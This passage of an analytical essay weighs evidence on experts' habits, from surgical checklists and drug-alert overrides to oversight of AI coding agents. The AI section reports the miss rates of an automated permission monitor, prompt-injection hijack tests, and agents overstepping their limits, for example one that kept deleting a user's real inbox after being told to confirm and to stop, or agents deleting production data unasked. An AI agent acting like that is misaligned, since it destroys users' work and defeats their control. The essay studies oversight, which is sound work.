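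Selection can also remove bold users at a higher rate than wary ones, for example if an employer takes agents away from careless staff. Suppose the retention rates in the first example were reversed, so that 5% of bold users and 30% of wary ones reached 750 sessions. Only 10 of the remaining 250 users would be bold, and selection alone would lower the average rate of auto-approve from 20% to 12%. If researchers found a rate of 40% among the people who stayed, those people must have changed more than the raw curve suggests.

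Even in research, pressure to publish doesn't have to reward bad methods. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models laboratories that can spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Having that option was enough to promote better science in the model.

Experience can also change behavior in different directions in different products. In its March report on how people use its Claude.ai chatbot, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand tasks over with a simple instruction, and more likely to work through them with the AI step by step. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern with auto-approve in Claude Code. The longer-standing users also had a success rate about five percentage points higher, or four after adjusting for differences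 such as task and country. Anthropic thinks they may have learned to use the chatbot better, but warns that its data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

Someone who dismisses a habit of experienced users as a selection effect therefore has to show in which direction selection biased the sample, just as someone who defends the habit has to show that users learned it from experience.

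### Telling selection from learning

For Claude Code, a simple test would be to check how often users who reached 750 sessions had used auto-approve in their first 50. They arrived with the habit if the rate was already about 40%, and developed it later if the rate was 20%.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, made a similar comparison for people who review code written by AI agents. They split each of 400 reviewers' records into an early and a late half. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. About half the reviewers approved more often in the late half, and 28% approved less often. Because the same people are in both halves, newcomers and departures can't explain the rise.

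The rise in approvals of agents' code still doesn't show that the reviewers learned anything. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end, while approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern. But they didn't measure code quality, and if the agents had improved, a careful reviewer would also have approved more and commented less. The sample was also selective, since it included only the 400 people out of 2,494 who had done at least ten reviews.

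It would help to record who leaves and why. *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers* breaks the bias into three links that researchers can check separately: whether past exposure is related to leaving, whether leaving changes later exposure, and whether leaving is related to the illness being studied. Leaving ends a user's exposure to a coding agent, so a company would need to check only the other two links, by finding out whether people who auto-approve more quit sooner and whether those who quit had more accidents. It could answer the first question from its logs, but for the second it would probably have to ask the people who quit.

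Researchers can also decide at random who gets the tool. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which ran in July and August 2026, assigned employees of a large IT company based in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one. Each person took part for only a day, which is too short for habits to form. Anthropic is running a longer experiment that gives social scientists access to Claude Code, but it had no results to report when it published its survey in May.

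To isolate the effect of experience, researchers could give half of a group an agent now and the other half the same agent six months later. They could then give everyone the same task on the same day and compare how the two halves supervised the agent. They would have to include people who had stopped using it, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection. A difference between the halves would show that access to the agent had changed how people supervise it. But people might have changed because they copied a successful colleague or lost interest in the prompts, so the researchers would also have to measure how many hazards each half caught.

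## Medicine: established practice tested against patients' outcomes

Hospitals count infections, complications and deaths, so medical researchers can often compare what experienced staff do with what happens to their patients. Some of the habits researchers have tested were dangerous shortcuts, and others were sensible responses to a badly designed system.

### Steps that doctors knew and skipped

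A central line is a tube that a doctor threads into a large vein near the heart, usually in a very sick patient. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units and up to 28,000 deaths from them.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended that doctors take five simple precautions: wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and take the line out once the patient no longer needs it. But when nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital spent a month watching doctors put in lines, the doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients, as the surgeon Atul Gawande reported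 in *The New Yorker* in 2007.

Experience gave these doctors little chance to learn that skipping steps was dangerous. The typical Michigan unit that Pronovost and colleagues studied began with 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. At that rate, a catheter that stays in for five days has about a 1.4% chance of causing an infection, so a doctor who skips a step will see nothing go wrong almost 99 times in 100. When an infection does appear, it comes days later, and nobody can tell which step would have prevented it.

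A programme at Johns Hopkins tried to make the steps harder to skip (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004). It trained staff, put all the supplies on one cart, introduced a checklist, and gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who broke the guidelines. Someone also asked every day whether the catheter could come out. Infections in the unit that ran the programme fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit, from 5.7 to 1.6, so part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

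Pronovost and colleagues then ran the programme in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, which together had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. They compared infection rates before the programme with rates over the next 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed there. The mean, which a few units with high rates can raise a lot, fell from 7.7 to 1.4.

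Doctors' habits had depended partly on what their hospitals supplied. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, and six weeks later 43 hospitals stocked it on their central-line carts. If Michigan's doctors had not been using chlorhexidine before then, the reason might have been that they didn't have it at hand, rather than that they saw no need for it.

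The study had no control group, because every unit wanted the programme and to choose when to start. Nearly half of the units supplied no infection figures from before they started the programme. The researchers also didn't watch doctors insert lines, so they couldn't show that doctors skipped fewer steps or tell which part of the programme helped.

Later studies make it likely that the programme did some good. *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme and found that infections fell faster than the general trend. But Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that in England's version, infections had dropped sharply in participating units and about as much in units that hadn't yet joined.

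Even with these doubts, the case counts against basing the rule on practice. Experienced doctors routinely skipped precautions supported by good evidence, and nothing suggests that they had found the precautions unnecessary.

### The surgical checklist in three studies

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, covered in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counts the sponges at the end. Most surgeons would say they already did these things.

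*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes the study that made the checklist famous, by Haynes and colleagues (2009). They recorded outcomes for surgical patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, introduced the checklist, and then recorded outcomes for later patients. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. But a study like this can't separate the effect of the checklist from anything else that changed at the same time, including the staff's knowledge that researchers were recording outcomes.

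Urbach and colleagues (2014) also compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, but under ordinary conditions. The Canadian province of Ontario had pressed its hospitals to adopt it, and the researchers used routine health records to compare the three months before each hospital did so with a three-month period afterwards. Neither complications nor deaths fell significantly. The study is by far the largest of the 13 reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

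The third study, by Haugen and colleagues (2015), used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order. Five surgical groups in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another. During the rollout, some groups were using it and others weren't, so the researchers could partly separate its effect from a general improvement in care.

| | Haynes | Urbach | Haugen |
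|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario | 2, in Norway |
| Operations without the checklist | 3,733 | about 109,000 | 2,212 |
| Operations with it | 3,955 | about 106,000 | 2,263 |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

The complication rates can't be compared across columns because the studies counted different things. Ontario's routine records probably missed many minor problems that the Norwegian study included.

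The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario, even though the effect was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. About 780 patients died in the three months before adoption, so a 20% reduction would have saved about 150 lives in the following three months. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the one from the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half.

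The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three, but it isn't decisive. It had only five groups, so chance can easily have produced an unlucky order. Most of the operations with the checklist necessarily came later than those without it, and the staff knew when they were using the checklist.

Smaller studies haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes one of 6,935 American patients that compared infection rates in seven specialties. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but rates in the other six specialties didn't change significantly. Even if the checklist had no effect, seven independent comparisons would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95^7).

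### Following a rule on paper

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, wrote in an editorial published with the study that the likely reason for the Ontario result was that the teams weren't really using the checklist. The hospitals had reported using it in more than nine operations out of ten, but those reports came from the staff, and ticking a box takes much less time than stopping to talk.

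Records can greatly overstate how much of a checklist staff complete. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compared patients' records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist's items, but the video showed 47%. The teams held the first two of the checklist's three pauses in every operation and the last in 80%, so a hospital that counted only whether the pauses took place would have found high compliance. On average, only about three-quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing during the pauses.

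Other hospitals have had the same problem. Colorado hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey found that use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then sent trained observers into ten of the hospitals and found that compliance was also incomplete in the 854 operations they recorded (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital and found that no team carried out every item, although the hospital had reported 100% compliance for those operations.

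These findings make Leape's explanation plausible, but nobody filmed the operations in Ontario, and people could use the same explanation to excuse any disappointing result. Anyone who claims that a checklist works when teams use it properly should measure how teams use it and predict beforehand which hospitals will improve.

The answer also depends on whether a rule-writer wants to know if surgical teams should do what the checklist says or if a government should require it. Poor compliance makes Ontario a weak test of the first question, but it is part of the result for the second, because a similar order elsewhere would probably produce similar box-ticking. The same distinction applies to approval prompts for AI agents. A log can show that a person approved every command, just as a patient's record can show that the team completed every item, even if nobody was paying attention.

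### Years in practice and quality of care

Patients tend to assume that a doctor with more experience gives better care. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai tested this in 2005 by reviewing 62 studies that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or their years since medical school:

| What happened with more years in practice | Studies |
|---|---|
| Performance declined on every measure | 32 |
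| Performance declined on some measures, with no link on the rest | 13 |
| Performance rose, then declined | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| Performance improved on some measures, with no link on the rest | 1 |
| Performance improved on every measure | 1 |

Only two of the 62 studies, then, found plain improvement. This is awkward for anyone who would let the longest-serving practitioners set the standard.

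However, most of the studies measured what doctors knew or how closely they followed guidelines, and few measured patients' outcomes. A senior doctor who ignores a guideline for good reason gets the same low score as one who has never read it. Using such scores to show that experienced doctors are worse assumes the guideline is right, which is the point in dispute.

Most of the studies also compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time instead of following the same doctors through their careers. Older doctors trained when different treatments were recommended, so they may do worse because their training is out of date rather than because practice has taught them bad habits.

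Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues avoided the first problem in 2017 by looking at deaths. They studied more than 700,000 hospital admissions of older Americans treated by hospitalists, doctors who care for whoever is on the ward during their shifts and so have little choice of patients. After they adjusted for differences between patients, 10.8% of patients with a doctor under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of patients with a doctor aged 60 or over. Among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, age made no difference.

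That exception suggests that how much someone currently practises matters more than how long ago they started. John Birkmeyer and colleagues similarly found in 2003 that surgical patients were less likely to die if their surgeon performed the operation often. "Experienced" can therefore mean at least two things, and a count such as 750 sessions with a coding agent combines how often someone uses the agent with how long they have used it.

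### When trials test what doctors already do

A whole profession can also be wrong. For years, doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause partly to protect their hearts, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks. A large American trial then randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo, and its researchers reported in 2002 that those on the combined treatment had slightly more heart disease. Doctors had mistaken a selection effect for a benefit of the hormones, since the women who took them were healthier and better off to begin with.

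To find out how common such reversals are, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and picked out 363 that tested an established practice. They counted a practice as reversed if it proved no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. They found 146 reversals (40%) and 138 practices upheld (38%). The other 79 results were inconclusive.

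The figure of about 40% covers only the practices that researchers chose to test, so it doesn't show that 40% of what doctors do is useless. Researchers rarely spend years testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting broken bones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 common practices are useless, and that researchers test half of the useless ones but only one in 20 of the sound ones. They will test 50 useless practices and 45 sound ones. Perfectly accurate trials would then reverse 53% of the practices tested, although only 10% of all practices are useless.

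A leading journal may also prefer surprising results, which would push the share up further. But some useless practices never face a trial, because they are profitable or because doctors are so sure of them that withholding them seems unethical, and their absence pushes the share down. The 38% upheld isn't a base rate either, since the most obviously effective practices are missing from it.

The share of reversals also depends heavily on which trials are counted. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 reversals among more than 3,000 trials, or at most 13%, but that total includes trials of new treatments, which can't reverse an established practice. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in ten years of cancer trials in leading journals, which is 4% of all 1,542 trials but 13% of the 495 that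 tested established practices.

These counts show that widespread use by trained people, sometimes for decades, isn't enough to establish that a practice works. When there are serious doubts about a practice, it shouldn't be very reassuring that most doctors follow it. The counts give less support to the broader claim that doctors are usually wrong.

### When doctors were right to override the computer

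Drug alerts are a better case for trusting what experienced users do. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Doctors override a great many alerts, which could mean that they have stopped reading them, as people do with browser warnings, or that the alerts are wrong.

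In a study by Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), doctors had overridden just over half of 157,483 alerts for patients outside hospital. Reviewers examined patients' records for samples of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. The share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about kidney function.

Allergy alerts are often wrong. The record may list a mild stomach upset as an allergy, or the patient may have taken the same drug safely for years, and the doctor can usually find this out by asking. Weak kidneys are harder to account for, because the doctor needs a recent blood test and has to remember how that drug's dose should change. Doctors' judgment therefore improved on the allergy alerts, but when doctors disagreed with a kidney alert, the alert was usually right.

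Other hospitals have found similar differences. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, which covers a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, prescribers and pharmacists were more likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts than to other kinds. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts (29%) appropriate.

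The kidney study also bears on whether exposure teaches people which alerts to ignore. The 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who had received fewer overrode 70% on average. Reviewers judged a slightly smaller share of the first group's overrides appropriate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if those prescribers had learned to pick out the false alarms. This doesn't prove habituation, because doctors who saw more alerts could have had different patients.

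Doctors can be right to override even alerts that sound serious. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Nearly half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two blood thinners. Some alerts were false because the software checked for the second drug over too long a period, and others because it did not account for patient data such as electrocardiograms.

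A reviewer's opinion that an override was "appropriate" doesn't show what happened to the patient. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) also checked for harm after 2,448 overrides in intensive care. They found 16.5 harmful or potentially harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Classifying an event as "potentially harmful" is partly a judgement too, but the gap suggests that the reviewers were identifying a real difference between the overrides.

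A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate could have forced doctors to obey every alert, including thousands of false ones, or accepted their habits and switched the alerts off, including the kidney alerts they were wrong to ignore. Once reviewers had judged the overrides by type, the hospital could remove the bad alerts and make the useful ones harder to dismiss.

### Colonoscopy after AI

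The alert studies examine whether doctors are right to reject a computer's advice. A Polish study instead raised the concern that doctors who work with a good system may do worse when it is off.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the rate can't measure the share of adenomas found. It can therefore change when the doctor sees different patients, even if the doctor's skill stays the same.

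Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

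| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, automation complacency would carry over to work done without AI.

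The main objection is that the doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that tired or hurried doctors could have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

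The third row of the table gives his first objection some support. If AI helps while it is on, and its only other effect is to weaken doctors when it is off, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. It was lower, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in which patients came would have lowered both figures. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates also fell the most, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. A comparison with doctors who never received AI, over the same months, would have helped to rule out these explanations.

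Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. But the gain over the first phase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

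Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the loss may be a lapse in attention that fades once doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, doesn't fit this explanation well. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. However, doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss.

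Surprisingly, the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian data found polyps in more patients than the experienced doctors did, in every phase. They may have overestimated the size of small polyps, and the two groups saw somewhat different patients. But the less experienced doctors also spent slightly longer on the examination, and Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees found more adenomas than consultants did. Laboratory tests confirm adenomas, so overestimating size can't explain that earlier result.

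In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. In one of the letters they were answering, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that detection fell but dispute that the fall must be bad. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can attend to something else, such as checking the folds of the bowel where growths hide. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice without it.

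Skill reallocation is a reasonable defence of many experts' habits, but researchers can test it. If doctors using AI have moved their attention somewhere useful, they should do better at whatever they now concentrate on. The Polish study didn't measure that. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination after AI arrived as before, which is mildly reassuring, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

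Researchers can test more directly whether experts notice an AI's mistakes by deliberately giving the experts wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, but the experts still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real system's would be, so the experiment can't show how often such errors happen in a clinic.

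## AI coding agents: approval habits tested with planted dangerous commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a planted test of people who approve a coding agent's commands. A planted test inserts a known hazard into normal work to measure how often people notice it. Researchers have run a similar experiment on radiologists, deliberately giving them wrong advice. The participants in Anthropic's test did badly, and the company cited the result when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. Researchers still disagree about what should replace approval prompts.

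### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, which may be right, but the rate alone is poor evidence. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects all the dangerous commands and nothing else will approve 99.99% of prompts, and one who rejects only a tenth of the dangerous commands will approve 99.999%, a difference too small to tell them apart.

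Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. This shows that they read some of what the agent presents. But they have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since they may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design. The gap could therefore arise even if they read both equally carefully.

### One dangerous prompt per session

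Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

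Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
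|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it stopped. Adding these testers to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If the vendor chose at random, the drop is good evidence of fatigue or habituation. But part of the drop could reflect who was in each group if people who went through prompts quickly were more likely to have seen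 50 before the dangerous one.

Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, though, because even early on the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving commands without checking them from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared much about code that wasn't theirs.

Catch rates this low make a prompt worth very little. In the earlier example of the checking rule, one action in 10,000 destroyed $5,000 worth of work, and checking took 25 cents' worth of time. Each prompt would prevent an average of about seven cents of loss at a catch rate of 13.6%, less than three cents at 5%, and about 45 cents at 89%. People who click without reading spend less than 25 cents' worth of time, but the interruption brings them almost no benefit.

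### How good is the automated check?

The experiment measured only one kind of error. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so it also matters how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode gives figures for both errors:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
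| First, quick pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass looks only at what the first one flagged. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted these extra misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. Users make the same trade when they stop reading prompts, but Anthropic made it deliberately and measured both the misses and the false alarms. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

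In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent test of the automated checks in Claude Code and two rival products, points to the same weakness. It reports that the checks improve when they have an explicit statement of what the user authorised.

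The August figure of 89% may be somewhat too high. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them. If they resembled the examples it used to tune auto mode, the check would have had an advantage over the testers. That could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for a 75-point gap.

### Whose habits did it test?

The testers in the experiment approved most of the commands they saw, including most of the dangerous ones they should have refused. This shows that routine approval can't substitute for careful review.

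It also shows that experienced users who turned off their prompts may have given up less protection than it seemed. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, reviewers like these testers would stop about 136, auto mode would stop about 890, and turning off the prompts with nothing in their place would stop none. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As with forced password changes, users were right that the procedure gave little protection, but what they did instead was no safer.

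The result may not carry over to people working on their own projects, who could lose a week's work if a command wiped their files. The testers had only a practice folder at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The experiment also didn't directly test the effect of long experience. It counted prompts within one session, so it can't show whether someone with 750 sessions catches more or fewer dangerous commands than a beginner. The study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues covers a longer period, and its breakdown by agent gives some evidence about why approvals rose. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for each of three agents. If better code from one agent were the reason,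 its rate should have risen more than the others. But all three agents could have improved together, and the researchers warn that they had too little data for a fully controlled test, because they could directly compare only one or two pairs of reviewer and agent.

Anthropic's experiment tested approval prompts but not monitoring and interrupting, which is its most important limitation for inferring oversight rules from users' habits. The company's February study had found that experienced users interrupt more often as they approve less, and this experiment can't show whether those interruptions stop anything dangerous. Researchers could test this fairly simply by having the agent appear to start a destructive command in a sealed-off environment while the user watches, then recording how many people stop it and how quickly.

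Speed matters because a deletion may finish before anyone reacts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had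 the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This is the only evidence about real harm, but it is much weaker than the experiment. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still a research preview, so its users had chosen to try an unfinished feature, and they may have had different projects or better backups. Some of the harm under manual approval may also have come from commands that never triggered a prompt, since about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Auto mode does not apply the broadest of those rules.

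Comparing only flagged sessions is also a problem, because the safety systems may flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious unrequested harm, so the two are equally safe. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Different flagging rates could therefore produce the whole gap, or hide a larger one. The rate of harm across all sessions, or better still per hour of agent work, would be more informative.

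### Anthropic's interest in the result

The company had a commercial reason to want this answer, because fewer approval prompts mean longer runs and more use of the product. In the same announcement, it reports that among business customers that had adopted auto mode, the people using it shipped about 25% more code changes. It also promotes a new model as more practical to leave running for hours.

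Anthropic has also changed its description of manual approval. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called asking before every file change and command "a safe default". Its engineering post said switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Five months later, auto mode became the default on individual and team plans. A later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

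Both statements can be true, because manual approval is safe only if people read the prompts. But the new default also applies to careful readers, unless they have chosen another setting. Anthropic's evidence is about the average tester and doesn't show that the roughly one in seven who stopped the command would be better off under it.

Anthropic brought in two outside firms to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, some of which Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic's fixes, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test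 shows little about what auto mode adds.

Willison had predicted that coding agents would have a *Challenger* disaster in 2026. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about attackers who plant instructions for the agent, and he wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved that problem. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

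### A test in which people did better

Yan's study suggests that reviewers can do better than Anthropic's testers did. In August 2026 Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

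That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, probably for several reasons. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, not dozens or hundreds, and each described the action in plain language. They also met an unrequested action every two or three prompts, which gave them good reason to keep checking. A programmer who might see one dangerous command in a year has far less reason to check. Yan's figure is therefore a rough estimate of what people can do when hazards are common and easy to understand. Anthropic's is probably closer to what they do in daily work.

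The two studies also counted different things. Approving a dangerous command is a mistake, but some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the unrequested help. For example, 88% of those who saw every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful, at least over such a short session. In the other, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They blocked about 40%.

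Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 written rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. This part of the study is exploratory, and Yan recruited some of the group after the original random assignment, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will protect themselves better if they can write the procedure.

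### What developers say about their own checking

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permission requests. But when asked how they handled the requests, fewer than half said they read them carefully, and a fifth said they approved by default. The respondents were not Anthropic's testers, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 13.6%. Still, it would be unwise to rely on what people say about their own attention when a test with planted commands produced such different results among similar people.

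About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost all said they were more willing to let an agent read things than change them. If people do what they say, some of their inattention is to the prompts that need attention least. However, the testers still approved most of the planted commands, which were dangerous.

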